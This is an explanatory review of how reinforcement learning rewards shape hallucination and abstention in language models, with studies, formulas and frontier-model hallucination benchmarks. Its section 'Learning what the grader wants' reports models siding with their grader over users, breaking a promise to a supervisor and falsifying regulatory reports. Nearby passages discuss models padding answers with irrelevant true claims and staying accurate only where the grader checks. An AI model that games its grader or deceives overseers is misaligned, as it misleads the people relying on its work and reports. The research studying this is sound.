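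The same rule applies when b is the reward for saying "I don't know". Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on school mathematics with a small model that was right about 70% of the time when it answered. When answering had a higher average reward than abstaining, no run ended with the model abstaining on nearly every question. A reward that teaches one model to answer could therefore teach a weaker one to abstain. This may partly explain why fine-tuning before reinforcement learning changes the result. However, Bottman and Oblomkov used small models and deliberately rewarded bluffs, and they didn't test the kinds of training that Yao and colleagues compared.

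Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, searched 58 sources for a comparison in which one specific change, with everything else matched, improved a model's reasoning and made it less reliable about facts. They found none, even after relaxing their statistical requirements. They stress that this reflects how researchers have designed and reported their studies, and doesn't show that the trade-off is absent.

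Yu and colleagues also describe the experiment that would test whether rewards cause models to answer when they should abstain. Researchers would start several runs from the same model and randomly assign each run a different reward, keeping the data, computing budget and training method fixed. They would then count each resulting model's false answers, useful answers and unnecessary abstentions on the same questions.

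## False statements inside reasoning that ends in a right answer

An accuracy-only check scores only the final answer, but the training update also applies to the reasoning before that answer. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Anirudh Atmakuru and Tanya Goyal, Cornell University) illustrates this with a question whose answer is Mount Everest. In its reasoning, the model puts the mountain in Arizona and gives its height as 3,000 metres. It then retracts these claims and answers correctly, so the rollout earns the full reward.

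Because basic GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, an update that makes the right answer more likely also makes the false statement that Everest is in Arizona more likely.

Real reasoning contains similar errors. When asked which island separates the two largest waterfalls at Niagara, one model first named the falls as Horseshoe and Bridal Veil, then replaced Bridal Veil with the American Falls. It correctly answered Goat Island, but in its reasoning it also linked the island to the "Niagara National Forests" and never corrected this. Goat Island is in a state park.

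Trying an idea and then dropping it works well in mathematics and programming. A model that miscounts the letter r in "raspberry" can reread the word and correct the count. But when a model tries to recall a fact, it has no text to reread, so its wrong guesses are just false statements.

### Testing what the models retained

Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models from the Qwen3 and Olmo families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on two sets of questions. For TriviaQA, they started from the developers' finished models. For QuALITY, a set of questions about 265 stories and articles, they started from pretrained models, trained them further on the texts and fine-tuned them on examples before reinforcement learning. The models had to answer the QuALITY questions from memory. Each set had 3,609 training questions and 1,000 held-out questions.

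During GRPO training, the researchers randomly picked one rollout with a correct answer for each question, skipping questions where all eight rollouts were right or all eight were wrong. GPT-4.1-mini then found a false statement in the reasoning and checked it against the story or the web. One of the researchers reviewed 200 of the TriviaQA statements by hand and agreed that 98% were false.

GPT-4.1-mini turned each false statement into a multiple-choice question, such as "Where is Mount Everest?", with the false statement as one of four options. The researchers recorded how often the last checkpoint before the rollout picked the false statement, and compared this with the average for all later checkpoints.

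They repeated the procedure with false statements from the held-out questions, which earned no reward, and from rollouts that ended in a wrong answer. In a separate test, they replaced one of the other options with "None of the above", a form of abstention. The table shows average changes in percentage points.

| Source of the false statement | False statement chosen, QuALITY | False statement chosen, TriviaQA | "None of the above" chosen, both sets |
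|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts with right answers | +5.66 | +4.01 | −7.23 |
| Rollouts with wrong answers | −0.17 | −1.98 | +7.94 |
| Held-out questions | +0.47 | −0.13 | −0.07 |

Across both sets, recall of the rewarded false statements rose by 4.83 points, compared with 0.17 for false statements from held-out questions, so general changes during training can't explain the increase. False statements from rollouts with wrong answers became no more likely on average, and the models chose "None of the above" more often, which links the increase more directly to the reward.

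On TriviaQA, recall rose almost as much for claims the model had retracted (3.8 points) as for claims it had not (3.9 points). This is likely because the update raises the probability of the false words themselves, and a later question can prompt the claim without the retraction.

The effect also persisted through several changes to the training. Scores were similar with PPO, and the models didn't forget the false statements during a second pass through the data. Adding a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its starting point, lowered the QuALITY average by only 0.52 points. But Atmakuru and Goyal tried only one weight for the penalty, 0.001. A related penalty prevented most of the forgetting in fine-tuning experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, so a stronger KL penalty might work better here.

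In a sample of rollouts that ended in a right answer, between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the reasoning contained a false statement, depending on the model and the questions. The TriviaQA figures are less certain because the model that labelled those sentences didn't search the web.

### From the reasoning to the answer

The study doesn't show how often users would see these falsehoods. A model that picks a false statement from four options may never write it unprompted, and Atmakuru and Goyal warn against reading their scores as a rate of hallucination in ordinary answers. All six models are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Training still raised accuracy on held-out questions, by an average of 3.2 points on TriviaQA and 8.9 on QuALITY after two passes.

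Two other results suggest that the effect could reach users. The probability that a model would write the false statement when asked the original question without answer options rose sharply after the update. Of 200 multiple-choice questions that the researchers inspected, 39 happened to include the true answer. On those 39, the models chose the true answer 27 times before training and 15 times after one pass, while their choices of the false statement rose from 8 to 14.

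Reasoning that contains false statements also more often ends in a wrong answer. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer each of 2,000 factual questions 100 times and checked the facts in its reasoning by web search. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the attempts with only true facts ended in a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

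Part of this gap exists because hard questions produce more errors of both kinds, but a gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. They studied a finished model, so their results don't show that rewarding false statements in training causes false answers later.

### Why harder questions have a larger effect

The models retained more false statements from questions with few right rollouts. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that this follows from the way GRPO calculates advantages. If k of G rollouts are right, and all the wrong ones earn the same reward, each right rollout has an advantage of

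A = √((G − k) / k)

The table gives values for groups of eight. The last column uses a result that Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. They showed that the update for a whole question is the difference between the average directions of its right and wrong rollouts, multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards.

| Right rollouts out of eight | Advantage of each right rollout | Multiplier for the whole question |
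|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | 0.33 |

In a group of eight rollouts, a question with one right rollout has the same multiplier as a question with seven. But the single right rollout receives all of the positive advantage, while the seven share it. A false statement in the only right rollout therefore gets seven times as much weight as a false statement in one of seven right rollouts. The ratio is the same in Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division by the standard deviation, because the two advantages are 0.875 and 0.125.

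This weighting is useful in mathematics, where a rare success may contain a method worth learning, but a rare success on a trivia question may be a lucky guess surrounded by false statements. Atmakuru and Goyal didn't test the explanation by changing the advantages while keeping the questions the same. Hard questions may also concern subjects the model has stored less about, which could make false statements easier to instil.

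### Three other explanations

Li and Ng (2025) explain the higher hallucination rates of reasoning models differently in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, a preprint later published as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*. In one comparison, DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6% on HaluEval-QA, which asks a model to judge which of two answers is true, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 51.8%. Li and Ng read 200 cases that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to false steps in R1's reasoning. In other cases, R1's reasoning was right but its answer contradicted it, or R1 reached a correct solution but kept reasoning and ended with a wrong answer.

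Some of their other scores are hard to interpret. Random guessing should give about 50% on HaluEval-QA, but a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on R1's reasoning scored 11.6%. A score so far below chance suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer, which is different from accepting a false one.

Li and Ng blame the accuracy-only reward for three problems. One is unstable training. Suppose a model has a probability p of answering correctly, and only right answers change it. The variance of the update, divided by the square of its average, is then

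(1 − p) / p

This is 1 when p is 50% and 99 when p is 1%. On a hard question, the model learns nothing from most attempts, and an occasional success changes it abruptly.

They also argue that a model has to keep trying varied answers to find the rare right ones, which increases the risk of false statements. Their proof assumes this need for variety and doesn't show that training preserves it. Reinforcement learning can instead concentrate probability on fewer outputs, and the held-out questions in Atmakuru and Goyal's study were meant partly to control for this.

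Training can still get stuck. A model that always gives the same wrong answer always gets zero reward, so nothing pushes it towards a different answer.

Unstable updates and getting stuck are better explanations for why training might fail to correct false answers than for why it would add new ones. None of the three explanations depends on false statements in rollouts with right answers, so all three could be true alongside the effect Atmakuru and Goyal measured.

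### Checking each sentence against evidence

The remedy that Li and Ng propose does act on false statements in successful rollouts. Factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization, or FSPO, splits the reasoning into sentences. A checking model compares each sentence with passages from Wikipedia and gives it a score of 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. Remarks such as "Wait" usually score 0. The reward for a rollout is

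reward = answer score + average sentence score

The answer score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer that follows two supported sentences, one contradicted sentence and one neutral sentence earns 1.25.

FSPO then changes the sign of the advantage for some sentences. If the Everest rollout has an advantage of +1.73, the sentence about Arizona gets −1.73, while supported and neutral sentences keep +1.73. In a rollout with an advantage of −0.58, a supported sentence gets +0.58. The model can therefore learn from true statements even when the final answer is wrong.

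Li and Ng trained three models on 2,000 factual questions with Wikipedia passages and about 8,000 mathematics problems. For the mathematics problems, they used the ordinary reward for the final answer. The table shows accuracy or the share of truthful answers before and after training. HalluQA contains questions in Chinese, and MATH-500 contains competition problems.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
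|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.2% → 58.4% | 48.0% → 83.0% | 39.5% → 52.0% | 35.7% → 75.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7% → 54.0% | 38.4% → 64.7% | 32.0% → 50.0% | 51.6% → 74.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4% → 41.1% | 36.7% → 67.1% | 12.2% → 42.0% | 33.1% → 68.3% |

These gains include whatever ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data would have achieved. To isolate FSPO's effect, Li and Ng also trained two other versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one with plain GRPO and one with the sentence scores in the reward but no changes of sign. FSPO did better than both versions on HaluEval-QA and MATH-500. Using more than 2,000 factual questions did not further improve results on HaluEval-QA, and with 8,000 the model did worse in mathematics.

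The results show that checking sentences can make a small model more truthful on these tests. They don't show whether FSPO stops a model from memorising its own false statements. Finding that out would require a test like the one by Atmakuru and Goyal.

The method also needs a reliable source for each question. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) criticises existing methods for depending largely on external knowledge to detect hallucinations. A model can also raise its factuality score by adding true but irrelevant statements. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes this problem in longer answers, so its reward combines accuracy with detail and relevance.

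### The cost of penalising every false step

A strict check could discourage useful exploration. For example, the model that Ma and Hewitt trained considered Venezuela and two other wrong countries before it correctly placed a dam in Mexico. If it had stated each guess as a fact, FSPO would have penalised all three. The model might then learn to settle on its first idea. It might also learn to phrase its guesses as questions, which would be better because "Could it be Venezuela?" isn't false.

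If a model retracts every false claim in its reasoning, the reasoning is arguably accurate as a whole, even though some of its sentences are false. Atmakuru and Goyal therefore consider it unclear how to reward such reasoning, and warn that penalising every false statement might suppress the behaviours that make reasoning effective.

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) supports this concern with an experiment on an arithmetic puzzle. Models first trained on examples of checking and backtracking, then went through reinforcement learning. Afterwards, models whose examples had all ended in wrong solutions did as well as those whose examples had ended in right ones. The examples helped because they showed checking and backtracking, which a penalty on every wrong step could discourage.

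Reasoning can help with simple factual questions too. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on SimpleQA Verified was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. Recalling related facts also helped. The model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but answered correctly after listing the kings. A penalty that made the model state fewer facts could therefore lower its accuracy, even if the facts it stated were more often true.

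Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, measured the effect of penalising flawed reasoning in mathematics. In three models, 20% to 40% of the rollouts with right answers contained faulty reasoning, such as a guess or a skipped step. When the researchers treated these rollouts as failures from the start of training, the model improved more slowly at first but finished better at competition problems than with the ordinary reward.

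One training method gives a reward of 1 for a sound solution, 0 for a right answer with flawed reasoning and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose a group of eight rollouts includes one right answer with flawed reasoning. If only two of the eight answers are right, the average reward is −0.625, so the flawed rollout's reward of 0 gives it a positive advantage. If six are right, the average is 0.375 and its advantage is negative. The model can therefore learn from flawed solutions while a problem is hard, but training discourages them once sound solutions are common.

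This works only if the checker is good enough. Ding and colleagues found that many existing models flagged trivial faults, such as an unsimplified fraction, so they trained their own. Their schedule may also suit mathematics better than factual recall. A flawed solution to a hard mathematics problem can be a step towards a sound one, but on hard trivia questions the schedule would reward false statements. Atmakuru and Goyal found that models retain false statements most on those questions.

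## Why rare and hard-to-check falsehoods are seldom penalised

A reward can discourage a false statement only if the model makes the statement during training and the grader catches it. Many fabrications are rare or hard to check, so training often leaves them unpenalised or even rewards them.

### One penalty per 5,000 answers

The average penalty per answer is

f × d × c

where f is the share of answers that contain a fabrication, d is the share of those fabrications that the grader catches, and c is the number of points a caught fabrication costs. If one answer in 1,000 contains a fabrication and the grader catches one in five, there is one penalty per 5,000 answers. Even at 10 points per penalty, the average cost is 0.002 points per answer. If adding specific details raises the average score by 0.01 points, the model gains five times as much from the habit as it loses from the occasional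 invention.

The fabrications that the grader misses earn as much as true statements would. Suppose a missed fabrication gains V points, a caught one loses L, and abstaining earns nothing. Fabricating stops paying on average only when

d(V + L) ≥ V

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives a similar condition for a system that can mislead an auditor. If the grader catches one fabrication in five, the loss has to be at least four times the gain, and if it catches one in twenty, at least 19 times.

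Because graders also flag some true statements, a larger penalty can fall mostly on sound answers. If the grader in the example wrongly flags one sound answer in 100, it will impose about 50 undeserved penalties for every deserved one.

GRPO partly compensates for rarity because a lone failure in a group gets a large negative advantage. But *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) points out that such failures are too rare to correct the model steadily.

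For a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, Bottman and Oblomkov worked out how the average push depends on frequency. If a model chooses between two kinds of answer and gives one of them with probability h, the push is proportional to

h(1 − h) × difference in average reward

With the same difference in reward, training pushes about 250 times as hard against a fabrication that appears in half of the rollouts as against one that appears in one rollout in 1,000. The push also weakens as training succeeds, and is about 90 times weaker by the time a fabrication has fallen from one rollout in ten to one in 1,000.

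A penalty on one question can also change answers to others. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's models, an update on one logic puzzle initially shifted the verdict on other puzzles almost as much as on that one. If penalties for inventing dates generalise in the same way, a few could discourage many different inventions, but the effects of rewarding lucky guesses would spread just as easily.

### Questions that no rollout gets right

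Suppose five of eight rollouts contain an invented name and the other three contain "I don't know". Under accuracy-only grading, every reward is zero, so every advantage is zero and training doesn't favour abstention over invention. With a penalty of 1 for errors, each abstention would have an advantage of +1.29 and each invention −0.77. But if all eight rollouts contain an invented name, they all receive the same penalty, and the advantages are zero again.

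Groups in which every rollout fails are common. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reports a training run with 16 rollouts per question, in which nearly 45% of groups were entirely wrong early on and about 35% were at the end. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a group of eight failures on a programming problem. Four rollouts ran out of space without running any code, one stopped after a single failed attempt, and three settled on a faulty program. GRPO can't learn from these differences, and a standard filter would discard the whole group.

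The model can still change when the advantage is zero. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that GRPO typically includes a KL penalty, which pulls the model towards its starting version. This penalty can't create a habit of abstaining, but it may preserve one that the starting version already had.

When training rewards only accuracy, the model learns only from questions it sometimes gets right, and on those questions guessing is sometimes rewarded. Questions it never gets right, where abstaining would help most, contribute nothing to training, so its behaviour on them depends largely on what it learned elsewhere.

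Partial credit can separate answers that would otherwise score the same, but it doesn't always favour honesty. As *CoRPO* (2025) points out, a wrong answer has a positive advantage whenever it scores above its group's average. Suppose a judge gives seven invented answers −0.8 each and gives −0.4 to an eighth that sounds more plausible. The average is −0.75, so training reinforces the eighth answer even though it is also invented.

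### What graders miss

Graders catch most errors when they can compare a short answer with a known one. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found that, on TruthfulQA answers, GPT-5-mini missed only 0.46% of the errors that people had identified. But GPT-5-mini also marked 8.5% of the correct answers as wrong, typically because they were hedged or incomplete, so even this grader could discourage a model from expressing doubt.

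When language models check for hallucinations without an answer key, their detection rates vary widely. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) reports that GPT models caught 9.3% of the hallucinations in one set of mental-health chatbot replies and 1.6% in another.

Search tools help systems find falsehoods, at least in legal citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in excerpts from real court briefs and added some false case summaries written by language models. They then asked several systems to find the false passages.

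| System | False passages caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no tools | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5, with search tools | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, with search tools | 62.8% | 76.1% |

With search, GPT-5 caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented holdings, but only 52.8% of wrong page references. Most of its flags were false alarms. About a quarter of the citations in the full dataset contained an error. If errors were rarer, false alarms would make up an even larger share of the flags.

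When facts are obscure, judges are more prone both to reject true statements and to miss false ones. The test included 132 genuine citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025), which tested older models, found that GPT-3.5 Turbo caught fewer false statements when the facts were less popular. Models fabricate most about obscure subjects, and a judge that relies on its own memory is likely to be least accurate on those same subjects.

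Comparing two answers doesn't necessarily make errors easier to find. In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025) altered scientific answers from Reddit, for example by changing "DNA" to "RNA". GPT-4o judged single answers correctly 67% of the time, but picked out the false answer in a pair only 60% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Newer judges may do better, but tests with planted errors can overstate how well graders find errors. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models had more trouble with natural errors than with errors that models had been told to make.

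People miss many errors too. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had online workers use web research to check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Individual judgements were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes were right 80.6% of the time. Individual accuracy reached 82.7% in a later round, after practice. A model with web search scored 87.7%. These figures include true sentences that raters correctly accepted, so they don't show how often raters caught errors.

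Combining the model with human workers gave the best results. On the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the workers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the workers for those sentences and the model for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and giving the workers the model's search results and quoted evidence raised it further to 91.3%. When the workers also saw the model's reasoning and verdict, they tended to accept its mistakes.

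Even experts can miss hallucinations when labelling summaries. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), people reviewed cases where models disagreed with the original human labels. The review raised the share of summaries labelled as hallucinated from 18.4% to 20.5% in one dataset and from 51.9% to 56.2% in another.

### The cost of checking long answers

The unassisted workers in the first round of Jain and colleagues' study rated about 25 sentences an hour. At that speed, one person would need about two hours to check a 50-sentence answer, and a majority vote would require several people to do the same.

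Automated checking also takes a lot of computation. GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps to check each legal excerpt, even though half of the excerpts had two citations or fewer. It had reached its 30-step limit in 36.7% of the missed errors that Liu and colleagues analysed. The longest brief they collected had more than 1,000 citations.

Reinforcement learning needs factual checks for every rollout. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* used VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into claims and compares each with search results. The original version took about two minutes per answer. Running many steps in parallel reduced this to less than five seconds.

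A reward that is easier to compute may measure something other than factuality. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) re-examined several published rewards and found that they gave credit for length, format or brevity instead. One looked up Wikipedia pages by title, but the test questions had no titles, so its score carried no information about factuality.

Developers can't use the training record to find errors the grader missed. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved this by comparing two hypothetical cases with the same grader, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are wrong. The rewards are identical, so the prompts, answers and model updates follow the same pattern in both cases. Developers need outside information, such as an audit of some accepted answers, to tell the cases apart.

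Missed errors can also reinforce themselves. As they make up more of the accepted answers, they contribute more to the update, which tends to make them even more common. Moya and colleagues show that other effects of training can outweigh this tendency.

### Learning what the grader wants

A model might learn to avoid only the falsehoods that its grader penalises. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested a related possibility in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They changed what four versions of OpenAI's o3 believed about their grader. The versions came from different points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training.

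To change these beliefs, they fine-tuned copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. For example, one copy learned that the grader prefers a certain programming style and users prefer the opposite, while another learned the reverse. If the two copies write different code, the difference shows whose preference has more influence.

Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Their choices among those three changed much less, which suggests the models hadn't simply become more responsive to the documents.

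The researchers then used documents in which the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagreed about honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

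If a model follows its grader in this way, penalties for checkable falsehoods may not make it careful about claims the grader can't check, because it could learn to be accurate only where accuracy affects its score.

Højmark and colleagues didn't test whether this happens with factual claims. They studied a single training run, mostly with short programming tasks, and the trend was weaker in some tasks. A model that breaks a promise or falsifies a report has the relevant information in its context, but a model that invents a birthday may not have the correct date, and it can produce a false one without any belief about a grader.

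### Missing penalties or missing knowledge

A model that lacks a person's birthday can still abstain, so missing knowledge alone doesn't explain why it invents a date. This rival explanation works only if the model also can't identify which of its answers are doubtful.

A model may fabricate because it can't recognise doubtful answers or because training penalises errors too weakly. Researchers can test these explanations by penalising errors more reliably without teaching the model new facts. If weak penalties were the problem, the model should mostly give up wrong answers. If it can't recognise doubtful answers, it can only abstain more often at random, and will lose right answers at the same rate as wrong ones.

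Some evidence supports the second prediction. The training in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* lowered the share of false claims in long answers by an average of 23.1 percentage points and raised the number of correct facts by 23%. The model trained on its own answers, so it probably did not improve by learning new facts. However, the final test used a version of the checker that supplied the reward, so some of the gain may reflect that checker's biases.

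Bottman and Oblomkov studied models that had learned to bluff on logic puzzles. Before reinforcement learning, they fitted a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether a conclusion followed from the given facts. The classifier still worked well in all ten of the bluffing models they tested. Given one puzzle whose conclusion followed and one whose conclusion didn't, it would rank them correctly 92% to 99% of the time. The reward had changed what these models answered without erasing the information they needed to answer honestly. This result may not extend to facts such as a birthday the model never saw, because the model can't work those out from the prompt as it can a logic puzzle.

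The rival explanation is more convincing for the confident errors Huang and colleagues found, where the models usually repeated the same false name when asked again. If nothing inside the model indicates that such an answer is doubtful, a penalty can't teach the model to withhold it while still giving true answers with the same confidence.

A more direct test would use two sets of questions about equally obscure facts and reliably penalise errors in only one set. If fabrications fell only in that set, checking would explain the difference. If they fell in both, the model would have learned a more general habit of caution. If the model could reduce its false answers only by giving up true ones at the same rate, the rival explanation would be right.

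## Hallucination rates across frontier models, 2024 to 2026

Developers and independent testers publish hallucination rates for most major models. These rates describe finished products, so each one reflects pretraining, post-training and the test.

### OpenAI's o1, o3 and o4-mini

When OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it reported that both gave more false answers about people than o1, their 2024 predecessor. The first two columns of figures below come from OpenAI. The others are calculated from them, assuming that both columns show shares of all questions and that the model declined to answer whenever it was neither right nor wrong.

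| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of attempts | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% | 30% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% | 80% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% | 75% |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 48% | 83% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 51% | 100% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 80% | 99% |

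On PersonQA, o1 failed to answer 53 of every 100 questions correctly, and it gave a false answer to 16 of those 53 (30%). o3 failed to answer 41 correctly and gave a false answer to 33 of them (80%). So o3 answered more questions correctly than o1, but when it didn't have the right answer, it was much less likely to say it didn't know. These percentages slightly understate guessing, because a lucky guess counts as a right answer.

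OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims, and so makes both more accurate claims and more false ones. The figures fit this explanation, since out of every 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1 and gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. If each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, o1 would score 31 and o3 would score 26, although o3 has higher accuracy.

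The difference was small on SimpleQA, where o1 already attempted 91% of the questions, which left little room for more guessing. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less about the world. The company could not fully explain the gap between o1 and o3 and called for more research.

### Opposite results from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5

Early in 2025 Vectara, a company that makes search software, used a detection model to check summaries of short documents. The detector flagged 14.3% of the summaries by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, compared with 3.9% of those by DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's pretrained base. Tests of this kind count added information as an error even when it is true, so R1 may have added more material without stating more falsehoods.

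Other tests of the same two models gave conflicting results. Yao and colleagues found that R1 answered more SimpleQA questions correctly than V3, but Li and Ng found that R1 was much worse than V3 at judging which of two answers was true.

Newer models don't always hallucinate less when summarizing either. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) cites Vectara results from July 2026 in which GPT-5.4 had a hallucination rate of 7% and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash had 3.3%. Vectara had changed its test documents by then, so these rates can't be compared with those for R1 and V3.

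In August 2025 OpenAI reported that, on prompts typical of ChatGPT use and with web search available, 4.8% of GPT-5's responses contained a factual error when it reasoned and 11.6% when it didn't. The rates for the previous generation were 22.0% for o3, which reasons, and 20.6% for GPT-4o, which doesn't.

These are shares of responses to everyday requests, and search could supply missing facts, so they are a poor guide to how GPT-5 would do on PersonQA. The two modes also use separately trained models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. But it shows that a reasoning model can make fewer factual errors than a model that answers directly. Part of the improvement over earlier reasoning models may come from abstaining more often, since GPT-5-mini declined far more SimpleQA questions than o4-mini in tests by Kalai and colleagues.

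### The first version of AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience gives the longest series of hallucination rates from a single independent tester. The denominator of each rate is the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly.

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark that November, Claude 4.1 Opus led with an index of 4.8, where zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. Only three models scored above zero. Anthropic's models did well mainly because they hallucinated less, while those from OpenAI and xAI did well because of higher accuracy. Jackson and colleagues also found that models from three laboratories led in the six subject areas, so an overall rate may not predict how a model does in law or medicine.

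Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with an index of 13. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that it was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4, the previous leader on accuracy, but its hallucination rate was 88%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

An unchanged rate can hide a real improvement. If n is the index and h is the hallucination rate as a fraction, then

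accuracy (%) = (n + 100h) / (1 + h)

Gemini 3 Pro answered an estimated 54% of all questions correctly and gave false answers to about 41%. Grok 4 must have answered about 40% correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was less accurate than that. Since Gemini 2.5 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88%, it must have given false answers to more than half of all questions. Gemini 3 Pro therefore gave considerably fewer false answers than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it was just as likely to guess when it didn't have the right answer.

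The table lists published rates for the first version, with each developer's models in order of release.

| Developer | Hallucination rate, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 86%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 92%; GPT-6 Astra: 51% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 88%; Gemini 3 Pro: 88%; Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview: 50% |
| xAI | Grok 4: 64%; Grok 4.20: 22%, then 17% after an update |
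| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: 36% |

GPT-5.5 combined high accuracy with frequent guessing. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026), it had the highest accuracy of any model in April 2026, at 57%. But it gave a false answer to 86% of the remaining questions, or about 37% of all questions. Its index score was 14 points higher than GPT-5.4's, mostly because it answered more questions correctly.

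Hallucination rates have sometimes fallen sharply from one release to the next. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports a rate 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 41 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's and its accuracy was four points higher, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). A model that only declined more often would have lost some right answers, so OpenAI must have improved Astra's knowledge, its judgement of when to answer, or both.

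A model that has learned few facts can also have a very low hallucination rate. The lowest rate in September 2026 was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. It stores few of the facts needed to answer correctly, so it must have declined nearly every question.

OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra originally gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI later changed. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found the original figure in archived copies of the post. A spokesperson told Fortune that OpenAI had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate, and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs and setups. Variation of that size can't explain the gap between 4.2% and the 51% reported by Artificial Analysis, so the two rates almost certainly measure different things.

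### Version 1.1 and the disputed figure for Gemini 4 Carbon

Version 1.1, from October 2026, needs a separate series. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company dropped easy questions, removed 600 it had published with the first version, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. Removing a question that a model answers correctly lowers the model's accuracy but doesn't affect its hallucination rate, which excludes correct answers. The other changes could move the rate in either direction.

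On this version, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had 11%. Google had given only selected users access to either model. Claude Opus 5.5 had 50%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The table's results for Carbon and two Claude models at their highest effort settings were calculated from published net scores, which is version 1.1's name for the index.

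| Model | Net Score | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

The accuracy of Carbon and Opus 5.5 is calculated from their net scores and hallucination rates. The hallucination rate of Fable 5.1 is calculated from its published accuracy and net score, and could be off by about four points because both of those figures are rounded.

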